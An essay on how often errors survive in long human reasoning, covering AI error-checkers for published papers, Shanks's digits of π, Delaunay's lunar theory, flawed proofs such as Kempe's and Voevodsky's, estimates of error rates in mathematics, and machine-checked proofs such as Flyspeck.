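*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors that peer reviewers had missed in 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas or calculations, and another removed false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

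The researchers examined all 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 of the papers to find out how often it was right. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Authors who accepted every flag would therefore have changed 53 correct passages. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or seriously confuse readers. One paper, for instance, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

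The people who built the checker also judged its flags, which might have made them generous. They chose only papers in which it had flagged at least one serious mistake, so its precision on other papers could differ.

The checker also missed 40% of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five of their own papers. If it had the same detection rate and precision on all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about six such errors. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

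*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) compared 11 AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30. These scores can't be compared directly with the 30% of errors that BMJ reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also discarded the first set of errors because the models found them too easily.

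Together, the 11 systems found 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once, so combining different systems helped much more than repetition. But if the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence. Omissions were also common among the mistakes people made in Panko's spreadsheet experiments.

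Litvak did not measure precision, so it is unknown how many of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers were correct. Another language model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions.

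## Historical records of long hand calculations

Some people spent years on a single calculation, far longer than any experiment on reasoning. Others later repeated a few of them with machines, so we can count the errors that remained.

### The Nautical Almanac

Nevil Maskelyne took charge of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1765 and soon set up a system for producing the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of astronomical tables. A sailor could measure the angle between the Moon and a star, look up the Greenwich time the almanac gave for that angle, and compare it with local time to work out longitude. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, the method could find longitude to within one degree, or 60 miles. Royal Museums Greenwich reports that the data for the first almanac, for 1767, were ready to print by the end of 1766.

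At that time a "computer" was a person who did calculations. The first computers hired for the almanac included George Witchell and Israel Lyons, whom Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne* describes as respected members of the mathematical community. Maskelyne had two computers do the same calculations separately, and a third person, the comparer, checked their results against each other.

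The office once caught two of its computers copying from each other. Copying was tempting because it halved the labour, and Royal Museums Greenwich describes preparing astronomical data as tedious and poorly paid work.

Suppose two computers separately calculate the same month's tables and each makes five mistakes. The comparer will find about ten disagreements and can ask for those figures again. If one computer copies everything from the other, the comparer will find none, and all five mistakes will be printed. If one copies only half of the tables, the comparer will find about five disagreements and may think the computers have become more careful. A comparer who knows how often honest computers disagree should therefore suspect copying when there are unusually few disagreements.

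Positions in astronomical tables change smoothly, so a checker can also find errors by looking at the gaps between successive figures, even if the figures were copied. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, for example, have gaps of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, which rise by two each time. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, the gaps become 3, 5, 8, 8 and 11, and the break in the pattern shows roughly where the mistake is. But this check can miss an error that changes a whole run of figures smoothly, such as a wrong constant in the lunar tables that both computers use.

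### Shanks's 707 decimals of π

William Shanks ran a boarding school in the north-east of England and calculated π in his spare time. Hayes (2014), in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*, reconstructs the work. Shanks used a formula that John Machin discovered in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

The arctangent of a small number x is the sum of the infinite series x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …. For arctan(1/5), Shanks calculated 506 terms to 709 decimal places each, then added and subtracted them.

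William Shanks published his calculation of π in three stages. The first 530 places appeared in January 1853, and his former teacher William Rutherford confirmed 440 of them. That spring Shanks extended the calculation to 607 places, and in 1873 he built on those figures to reach 707. An independent calculation published in 1854 confirmed the first 500 places, but apparently nobody checked the rest until 1945. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had doubts about Shanks's work, but Time magazine later wrote that the world had accepted the figures "with unquestioning awe".

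Shanks's digits of π were wrong from the 528th place. The first mistake was in the term 1/(497 × 5^497), whose digits repeat in a cycle of 210. To extend this term past 530 places, Shanks only had to copy digits he already had, but he seems to have skipped a zero at the 531st place, which moved all the later digits one place to the left. Machin's formula in effect multiplies arctan(1/5) by 16, so the error appeared earlier in π, at the 528th place.

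Shanks made at least four more mistakes. Ferguson, Smith and Wrench (1947), in *A New Approximation to π*, report that his value of arctan(1/5) has a wrong digit at the 533rd place and errors starting near the 569th and 602nd. His value of arctan(1/239) goes wrong near the 592nd. Ferguson thought that the error at the 569th place came from cutting one term short. Hayes found that this would not produce Shanks's figures, but that dropping five digits and closing the gap would. The causes of the last two errors are still unknown.

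Shanks could have checked his work many times without finding the missing zero. Adding the terms again would have given the same wrong total, because one of them was already wrong. Repeating the division that produced that term would have confirmed the original digits but not revealed the error in copying them. He also could not have spotted the error by looking at the total, because the digits of π have no visible pattern.

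### What Ferguson's formula added

D. F. Ferguson, who taught at the Royal Naval College, used a mechanical desk calculator and a different formula:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

He describes how he checked each term of arctan(1/4) as he went:

1. He found each power of 1/4 by dividing the previous one in the series by 16.
2. He multiplied the result by 4,096 and compared it with the power three places earlier, which tested the last three divisions together.
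3. He divided the power by the odd number that the series required.
4. He multiplied the answer by 16 times that odd number and compared it with the previous power.
5. After copying the term for the final addition, he multiplied the copied digits by the odd number again.

The last check would have caught Shanks's missing zero, because it tested the digits that went into the sum. Ferguson also used the fact that arctan(1/20) and arctan(1/1985) add up to arctan(5/99). He calculated arctan(5/99) separately, and the two results agreed to 710 places.

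A calculation with a different formula would not repeat a copying slip from Shanks's sheets, as a recheck of them might, because its terms are all different from Machin's. If the two results agree, both are almost certainly right, since even 20 digits would match by chance only once in 10^20 cases. A disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. According to MacTutor, Ferguson rechecked his own work and the disagreement remained.

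John Wrench and Levi Smith then used Machin's formula to confirm all 710 places of Ferguson's value of π. Smith had calculated arctan(1/239) between November 1940 and February 1944. The pair compared its terms with Shanks's only when the work was nearly complete, so Shanks's figures could not influence them. Their calculation of arctan(1/5) was less independent, because they checked and extended Shanks's published terms.

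Wrench and Smith printed 808 places, but no second calculation covered the last 98. Comparison with modern values of π shows that their digits are wrong from the 723rd place. They had done many calculations twice and had tested some of the long sums every hundred places by comparing remainders after division, but they still missed an error. Both Shanks's calculation and theirs went wrong soon after the independent check stopped. Shanks's first wrong digit was 28 places beyond the digits others had confirmed by 1854, and theirs was 13 places beyond Ferguson's last digit.

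### Delaunay's lunar theory

The French astronomer Charles Delaunay calculated the Moon's motion mainly in algebra. The Earth and the Sun both pull on the Moon, and no simple exact formula describes the resulting motion. Delaunay approximated it with long sums of sines, each multiplied by an algebraic expression in quantities such as the eccentricity of the Moon's orbit. Astronomers could then insert new measurements without redoing the algebra. According to Olley's *A task that exceeded the technology*, he worked for 20 years and published the theory in two volumes, in 1860 and 1867, totaling 1,800 pages.

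Delaunay repeatedly changed variables to remove the periodic parts of the equation governing the Moon's motion. He carried each change into the formulas for the Moon's longitude, latitude and distance. Finally, he replaced his working constants throughout with more convenient ones. An early mistake could therefore enter many later formulas.

To keep the work finite, he dropped terms that were products of too many small quantities. A term's order is the number of small factors in it, with some counted twice or more. He aimed for order 7 in longitude and latitude.

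The mathematician Arthur Cayley thought that nobody was likely to check Delaunay's calculation of the Moon's motion. In principle, someone could put Delaunay's formulas back into the equations of motion and see whether they fit, but *Note on the Lunar Theory* (Cayley, 1892) estimated that this would take more labour than deriving them, and possibly much more. For long algebra done by hand, checking the final answer therefore does not always take less work than deriving it.

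In *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, Deprit, Henrard and Rom (1971) solved Delaunay's problem again by a different method, using a computer program that manipulated algebraic expressions. Deprit (1996) recalled in *L'algèbre symbolique en mécanique céleste* that one stage ran for 28 hours without a break. To check the program, the three compared its results with Delaunay's term by term.

| Part of the theory | Sine terms | Terms with errors | Corrections |
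|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 460 | 38 | 49 |
| Latitude | 423 | 35 | 45 |
| Motion of the perigee, the Moon's closest point to Earth | | | 4 |
| Motion of the node, where the orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit | | | 3 |
| Parallax, which gives the distance | | 0 | 0 |

There were 101 corrections in total, and about 92% of the sine terms in longitude and latitude needed none. Some of the errors were tiny, such as a numerator of 2,056,689 that should have been 2,056,609. Others were serious, including one in a major term of the longitude.

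Deprit and colleagues do not say how many of the 101 corrections stem from earlier errors. They found a faulty addition at an earlier stage of Delaunay's work and think it may explain some of the seven errors in the motions of the perigee and node. Other corrections may also share a cause, so the number of original slips could be far below 101.

The count leaves out two kinds of fault. Delaunay cut off some of his starting formulas one order too early, and Deprit and colleagues list 12 terms that he should have included. He also added selected terms of orders 8 and 9 to the longitude. The astronomer Henri Andoyer claimed in 1901 that most of these were wrong, and a spot check supported Andoyer's claim. As with Shanks, Delaunay's results were worse where he had extended the work beyond its original range.

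These errors went unnoticed partly because few people used the theory. Olley notes that no set of predictions from it was available until 1911, so astronomers had little chance to notice when it disagreed with observations. A few specialists compared parts of it with their own results. Ernest Brown, who later produced a more accurate lunar theory, showed in 1897 that two coefficients in the motion of the node were wrong. He corrected one, but proposed changing the other from 73,423 to 73,413, when the right number was 72,873.

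### A residual error rate for hand calculation

One way to estimate Shanks's residual error rate is to count each digit he wrote in a term of either series as one step. The terms shrink steadily, so on average about half the digits in a row are leading zeros, which he didn't need to calculate. That leaves about 130,000 digits for the first 530 places, and about 41,000 more for extending both arctangents to 609 places.

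Delaunay's steps are harder to count, so the table below uses both 100 and 1,000 steps per published page. It also counts the 101 corrections both as separate slips and as the results of 20 original slips. These assumptions are guesses meant to show how wide the range is.

| Calculation | Steps | Surviving errors | Residual error rate | Chance that 5,000 such steps contain no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
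| Shanks, first 530 places | 130,000 | None | Probably below 1 in 43,000 | Above 89% |
| Shanks, next 79 places | 41,000 | At least 5 | About 1 in 8,000 or higher | 54% or less |
| Delaunay, 100 steps per page, 101 slips | 180,000 | 101 | 1 in 1,800 | 6% |
| Delaunay, 1,000 steps per page, 20 slips | 1.8 million | 20 | 1 in 90,000 | 95% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. The limit in the first row is the error rate at which 130,000 digits would have a 5% chance of being error-free.

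Even the highest error rate in the table is about 18 times lower than the bottom of Panko's range of 1% to 5% per action. His range counts errors made before checking, so checking probably explains much of the gap, but smaller steps and unusual care could explain some of it.

Shanks's error rate clearly wasn't constant. Two of the five known errors are only two places apart and may belong to the same copying slip. If there were four separate slips and every digit was equally likely to be wrong, the chance that all four would fall in the extension is about 0.3%. Rutherford's check may have helped keep errors out of the earlier digits. Shanks also wrote the extension quickly, in about two months, although repeating decimals made that part of the work easier. Hayes suggests that Shanks may have been hurrying to get his book to subscribers, or that his eyesight may have been starting to fail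 at 41.

### Which calculations people remember

Delaunay's theory was worth checking a century later because astronomers already thought highly of it. Less successful calculations are easier to forget. George Airy, another Astronomer Royal, tried to improve on existing lunar theories in the 1880s but gave up after discovering an error in his own calculations, according to Olley. An earlier theory by Giovanni Plana disagreed with Delaunay's in places, and Cayley (1862–63), in *Note on Plana's Lunar Theory*, found that Plana had left out a factor, which probably caused some of the discrepancies. If all the long calculations of the period were included, the average error rate would probably be higher than Delaunay's. Including Shanks may bias the picture the other way, since people now remember him largely for his mistakes.

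Someone else could also reach the result of each of these calculations independently. Ferguson could calculate π without Shanks's sheets, and Deprit and colleagues could find the same coefficients as Delaunay without his transformations. Where nobody has a second way to reach a result, an error as small as Shanks's missing zero could remain indefinitely.

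## Historical records of long mathematical proofs

Someone can check a long calculation by trying to reach the same figure with another method, but testing the general claim of a long proof means reading the proof, finding a new one or looking for a counterexample. Each of these took years, sometimes decades, in three cases where mathematicians had accepted a wrong or incomplete proof.

### Kempe and the four colours

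In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The proof stood until 1890, when Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, found a flaw in it.

Kempe's method was to remove one country, colour the rest of the map, and put the country back. He could always choose a country with at most five neighbours, because every map has one. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the returning country. If they use all four, some of them have to change colour.

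Kempe started from a red neighbour of the removed country and considered every country he could reach from it by passing only through red and green countries. Mathematicians now call this a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two adjacent countries the same colour, because any red or green country that borders the chain already belongs to it. If the chain leaves out the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the removed country. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the removed country that no chain of blue and yellow countries can cross, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the ring frees blue or yellow instead.

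This argument is correct for a country with four neighbours. With five, one colour appears twice, as when the neighbours are blue, red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. In the hardest case, a red-green ring passes through the red and green neighbours, and a red-yellow ring passes through the red and yellow ones. The red-green ring separates the second blue neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe could turn that blue neighbour yellow by swapping blue and yellow on its side of the ring. The red-yellow ring separates the first blue neighbour from the green one, so he could turn that blue neighbour green by swapping blue and green on its side of the ring. He made both swaps and concluded that blue was free for the country itself.

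Either swap is safe by itself, but the two rings can cross at a shared red country. The first swap may then turn some yellow countries in the red-yellow ring blue, which breaks the ring. The second swap can then spread to the green neighbour and turn it blue, so blue is still not free. Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

A reader who checked the two swaps one at a time would have approved both. Kempe's mistake was to assume, without writing it down, that the first swap does not affect the second.

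The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published a second proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880, and Julius Petersen pointed out a flaw in it in 1891. Heawood's map refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem, since the map can be coloured with four colours. Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough, and Kempe admitted that he could not repair his argument. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a very large number of cases.

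### A missing case in the classification of finite simple groups

Kempe's proof contained a false step, whereas the classification of finite simple groups lacked part of its proof. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. In *Mathematical knowledge management is needed*, Hazewinkel (2004) estimates that proving there are no other exceptions takes well over 5,000 pages. About a hundred mathematicians wrote those pages, in hundreds of articles.

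Mathematicians divided the classification of finite simple groups into cases. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But one case, the quasithin groups (roughly, the small groups in one main branch of the proof), depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

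Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, describe the philosopher Don Fallis's terms for gaps in proofs. In an enthymematic gap, the mathematician has checked the details but left them out. In an untraversed gap, the mathematician has not checked them, and if nobody else has either, the gap is universally untraversed. Fallis thinks that mathematicians often accept proofs with universally untraversed gaps. A reader can't tell from the written proof which kind a gap is. Part of the quasithin case in the classification of finite simple groups was a universally untraversed gap for about twenty years.

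Dividing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into cases made the gap easier to repair, because Aschbacher and Smith could supply the missing case without redoing the others. It also made the gap easier to ignore, because mathematicians in other fields could use the theorem without knowing that one case was unfinished. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier mathematicians had overlooked because they relied on a miscalculated value for one of the 26 sporadic groups.

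### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work that grew out of the field of motivic cohomology. His lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014) describe how errors persisted in that field and in his own papers.

Soon after Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. A corrected proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument, did not appear until 1993. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by using a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93, but the proof of a key lemma in that paper was also wrong.

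From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that one of its lemmas was false as stated. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, when he gave a series of lectures and the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications of the original, and published the correction in 2006.

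If ten groups had each independently had even a 20% chance of finding the mistake, there would have been an 89% chance that at least one found it. The groups' misses were probably correlated because they trusted the same author. Voevodsky concluded that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from someone they trust and resembles arguments they know are correct.

Voevodsky's other error lasted much longer. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem connecting two classes of mathematical objects. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson released a paper whose argument implied that their main result could not be true. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until autumn 2013.

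Voevodsky gives two reasons for the delay in recognizing that the theorem was false. The first is that Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. Shanks and Ferguson's conflicting values of π had similarly left it unclear whose calculation was wrong. The second is that Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by then. Other researchers had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but none challenged the two mathematicians. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky eventually added a warning to his list of publications that Simpson had shown the theorem to be false.

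Voevodsky was careful. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. His experience with errors persuaded him to do his own mathematics with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

### How common errors are

Three famous cases are little evidence of how often published proofs are wrong. Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) reports searching for a collection of data on this and finding none. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, gathers many anecdotes and admits that nearly all discussion of the subject, including that essay, is anecdotal. The only careful count of human judgments is in *Errors in Proofs* (2019), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. He classified 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist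 who read closely, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews new papers.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Davis, cited by Frans and Kosolosky | Half of published proofs contain errors | A remark in a 1972 article |
| Ralph Boas, cited by Gwern | Perhaps half of proofs are wrong, but most new results are true | An editor's impression, as a colleague recalled it |
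| A mathematician cited by Gwern | About 1% of papers are seriously flawed | Personal impression |
| Lamport | 33% of papers contain an error and 13% a false result | 28 and 11 of the 84 reviews |

Lamport counted an incorrect statement as an error only if the author seemed to have believed it, which excludes misprints but requires guessing what the author believed. He had first classified the first 51 reviews about 25 years earlier, and he found it reassuring that his new count matched the old one. But he couldn't decide about one review, and he chose the classification that made the counts match. He had also been telling audiences for years that a third of papers contain false theorems, when his data showed that a third contain errors of any kind.

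Even if Bergman's papers were a random sample, 84 is so few that the true share with errors could range from about 24% to 44%. All the papers were in his own area of algebra. Lamport saw no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he had no data from them.

If a typical paper has 300 steps and errors are independent, a residual error rate of about one in 740 steps would leave an error in one in three papers. This rate is higher than any of the estimates for Shanks and Delaunay, although a step in a research paper is usually much larger than a digit or a term. Bergman probably missed some errors, so the actual rate would be higher.

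Errors also spread from paper to paper. Eight of Lamport's first 51 reviews reported false results, and two of those results were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. If 13% of papers contain a false result, the chance that all ten papers behind a theorem are sound is only about 25%. If mathematicians relied on all papers equally, mathematics would be in much worse shape than it appears to be. They probably rely more on results that many others have already used and tested.

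More recently, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used an automated system to check more than 37,000 papers and reported errors in works by Leonhard Euler and by living Fields medallists. It reported error rates of 6.5% in geometric topology and 9.6% in numerical analysis. These figures can't be compared directly with Lamport's because they depend on how many errors the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

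Retractions and published corrections are an even weaker guide. Frans and Kosolosky cite Joseph Grcar's finding that mathematics journals publish far fewer corrections than journals in other fields. They doubt that mathematicians make fewer errors, and note that editors rarely invite corrections and that some prefer authors to post them on personal websites. They also describe how Theodore Hill found several counterexamples to a published paper. The journal's correction left out many of the flaws he had reported and added a new false claim, even though he had already sent a counterexample to it.

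Peer review doesn't provide a count either. In a survey that Frans and Kosolosky cite, researchers asked 27 editors of mathematics journals whether referees should check all proofs in detail. Of the 11 who replied, five said all proofs and six said some. One of the five added that in practice he was happy to find a referee who checked some. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson thinks that most papers in most journals get even less checking, and that many referees read the introduction and only glance at the proofs.

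There is no reliable estimate of how often published mathematics is wrong. Existing estimates range from about 1% to 50%, but they count different things, and none comes from a random sample of papers that experts checked thoroughly. Hazewinkel recalls that a graduate student in the 1970s counted about 200,000 new theorems a year. If 1% of those were false, mathematicians would be publishing about 2,000 false theorems a year, far more than all the well-known cases combined.

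In *Reasons to be concerned*, Bernstein says he has begun to measure the error rate in one pool of papers. If two people read the same papers, the overlap between their findings could be used to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so the 15 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 30. If hard errors escape both readers, the total is higher.

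### Do theorems survive when their proofs fail?

According to Gwern's summary of the anecdotes, proofs are often wrong but the results are usually right. German mathematicians preparing Hilbert's collected papers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the errors. In a story Gwern quotes from Gian-Carlo Rota, this took her three years, and she could fix everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls four substantive errors in his publications, none of which affected a paper's main message.

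This pattern is plausible, because mathematicians usually have evidence from examples before they try to prove a theorem. But the anecdotes are likely to exaggerate how often theorems survive:

- Mathematicians put more effort into repairing important results. Taussky-Todd spent three years on Hilbert's papers, and hardly anyone would do that for an obscure author.
- People often count a theorem as having survived even if the repair changed it. Voevodsky's original lemma was false, but most accounts stress that the main theorems were saved.
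- A complicated proof of an uninteresting result may never get a careful reader, so a false theorem can remain in the literature without anyone finding out.

A bias in the opposite direction may cause false theorems to be overrepresented among known errors. A counterexample can expose a false theorem to someone who has never read the proof, as Simpson's did, but finding a flaw in the proof of a true theorem requires reading the proof.

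Lamport's sample is less exposed to the first of these biases, because Bergman reviewed ordinary papers as well as important ones. Of the 28 papers with errors, 17 contained no false results. This only weakly supports the claim that most results survive, because with such a small sample, the true share of flawed papers without false results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

False theorems can also last a long time. Gwern mentions Josip Plemelj, who published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems in 1908 and died in 1967 believing it was right. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. In cryptography, a false proof can leave a system open to attack. Bernstein lists a 2004 proof that an encryption scheme called OCB2 was secure. The scheme became an international standard, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and practical attacks on the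 scheme. Intuition about typical cases offers little protection in cryptography, because attackers look for exceptions.

### Avigad's answer to his puzzle

Avigad asked how mathematicians can trust any long proof when they make so many mistakes and a single wrong inference invalidates a formal proof. He answered that ordinary proofs are more robust. An ordinary proof can contain a misstated lemma and still give good reason to believe that a correct formal proof exists, as long as readers can see how to fix the lemma.

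He thinks mathematicians write proofs to make this possible. They reduce how much a reader must check, make errors as conspicuous as possible, and provide more than one way to reach a result. A second route doesn't guarantee that the result has been proved, since Kempe's and Tait's proofs of the four color theorem were both flawed.

Avigad then lists eight more specific strategies:

| Strategy | How it can limit errors |
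|---|---|
| Reason by analogy | Readers who know a similar proof can concentrate on what is different. |
| Modularise | Readers can check or replace one lemma without touching the rest. |
| Generalise | A lemma with few assumptions is easier to refute if it is false. |
| Use algebraic abstraction | A proof from a short list of axioms applies to every structure that satisfies them. |
| Collect examples | Readers can test each claim on familiar and unusual cases. |
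| Classify | Readers who know the main types of case notice when an assumption is missing. |
| Develop complementary approaches | A different proof may expose an error or support the result. |
| Visualise | A diagram can show why a step works or suggest a counterexample. |

Some of these strategies conflict. A second proof, for instance, gives the reader more to check. Still, mathematicians often prove a theorem in more than one way. The law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, has more than 200 published proofs. When two approaches disagree, mathematicians may take a long time to find out why. Gwern quotes Vaughan Jones, another Fields medallist, who sometimes spent months with two apparently watertight arguments for opposite conclusions.

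In *Modularity in Mathematics* (2017), Avigad argues that mathematical knowledge consists of parts with limited interactions, much like a well-designed machine. He and Rebecca Morris studied how proofs of one of Dirichlet's theorems about prime numbers changed over time, and attributed many of the advantages of later versions to greater modularity. This benefit depends on the parts really being separate. Kempe, for example, treated his two swaps as separate when one could affect the other.

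### Two strategies applied to a short proof

The following argument contains an error. Let A and B be two ways of rearranging something. Suppose that doing A m times restores the original arrangement, and so does doing B n times. The claim is that repeatedly doing A and then B will also eventually restore it. The proof is that doing the pair mn times amounts to doing A mn times and then B mn times, each of which leaves the arrangement unchanged.

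A reader who follows Avigad's advice to modularise will state the middle step as a separate lemma: for any a, b and k, doing a then b, k times over, has the same effect as doing a k times and then b k times. The lemma is then easy to test on three cards in the order ABC, where a swaps the first two positions and b swaps the last two. Doing either swap twice changes nothing, so if the lemma were true, doing the pair twice would also change nothing. But the first pair turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, and the second pair leaves the cards as CAB, so the lemma is false.

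Testing the main claim on the same cards would not have exposed the error, because a third repetition restores ABC. The claim is true for any pack, since a pack has only finitely many arrangements. The reader needs both the lemma to isolate the doubtful step and the example to refute it.

The main claim is also false. Let a and b be reflections of a plane in two lines that meet at an angle of one radian, about 57 degrees. Doing either reflection twice changes nothing, but doing one and then the other rotates the plane by two radians. Because π is irrational, no number of these rotations adds up to a whole number of turns. Both the lemma and the claim become true if we assume that a and b have the same combined effect in either order. Avigad uses the same false lemma, in algebraic notation, as an example of a mistake that a competent reader who knows the main types of group will spot immediately.

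This example shows how the strategies can work, but not how often they do, and Avigad offers no measurements. The mathematicians in the historical cases knew most of these strategies and still missed the errors for years.

### Larvor's reply

Avigad presents his list as a defence of the standard view that an ordinary proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal one. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that the list doesn't favour that view, because the strategies help to make an ordinary proof sound in its own terms and none of them refers to a formal proof. Critics such as Yehuda Rav, who thinks ordinary proofs depend on meaning in ways formal logic can't capture, could accept every item on the list.

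Larvor also argues that Avigad wavers over what an ordinary proof is. When Avigad compares it to compressed data, he seems to treat it as an abbreviated formal proof. But he also compares judging a proof to judging the characters in *Pride and Prejudice*, which requires understanding the story. Larvor prefers the second comparison and gives the example of a proof that, for any two potatoes, a closed loop of the same size and shape can be drawn on both skins. The reader imagines pushing one potato partly into the other, and the line where the skins meet is a loop on both. Someone could translate this argument into formal logic, but readers are convinced by imagining the potatoes rather than by expanding an abbreviated formal proof.

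Larvor is right that the strategies don't show which of the two views is correct, but Avigad's defence doesn't depend on that. He was answering the objection that fallible people could never meet such a strict standard. Larvor accepts that sound ordinary proofs can in principle be made formal, so any habit that makes ordinary proofs sound also helps them meet the formal standard. Larvor's objection about the nature of ordinary proofs is stronger, because Avigad's explanation is incomplete until he says how readers get from meaning to a formal proof.

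Larvor observes that most of Avigad's strategies would also be good advice for lawyers and historians, and almost all of them for philosophers. Yet people in those fields agree far less than mathematicians do, so the strategies can't fully explain why mathematics is reliable. Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians usually agree that a step is wrong once someone points it out. Kempe conceded when Heawood showed where his proof failed, while Simpson, who couldn't identify the faulty step in the proof he challenged, waited 15 years for a concession.

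## Machine-checked proofs as an audit of human reasoning

Most accepted proofs have never been checked as closely as Heawood checked Kempe's. A proof assistant requires that scrutiny because it rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. Mathematicians who translate an accepted proof into its language are therefore also auditing the judgment of the people who accepted it.

### How a proof assistant works

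The core of a proof assistant is its kernel, a small program that contains the rules of logic and accepts a proof only if every step obeys them. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a complete proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" takes two lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement, where h is a given proof of "P and Q". The second line is the proof. It pairs the right half of h, which proves Q, with the left half, which proves P, in that order. If someone keeps the halves in their original order, Lean rejects the line because the first item proves P where the statement requires Q.

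Nobody writes a long proof entirely in steps this small. Mathematicians use tactics, programs that search for the missing steps, and build on a library of earlier results. Tactics can have bugs, but the kernel checks every step they propose. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that Lean's designers kept the kernel small so that people could audit it. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says that millions of lines of other code may be untrustworthy as long as the kernel is sound. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model found the proof.

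If a proof checker's kernel is sound, it detects every step that breaks the rules of its logic, and it is as reliable on the last step as on the first. Writing the proof in a form the kernel can check takes work.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of mathematics and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and an editor told Hales that they had run out of energy.

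Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof formally. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. They found several kinds of errors during the work.

The proof relies on a list of graphs (networks of points and lines) that covers every form a counterexample could take. Tobias Nipkow and two colleagues confirmed in 2006 that Hales's list of 5,128 graphs was complete, but they needed only 2,771 of them. The surplus entries had made some extra work for Hales but done no harm. In 2010 Hales and five colleagues published a list of errata and filled a gap in the original argument. Nipkow later found a bug in the program that Hales used to list the graphs for a revised version of the proof. This was potentially the most dangerous fault, because a program that misses a graph could miss a counterexample. None of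 the errors affected the conjecture itself.

### Feit–Thompson and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

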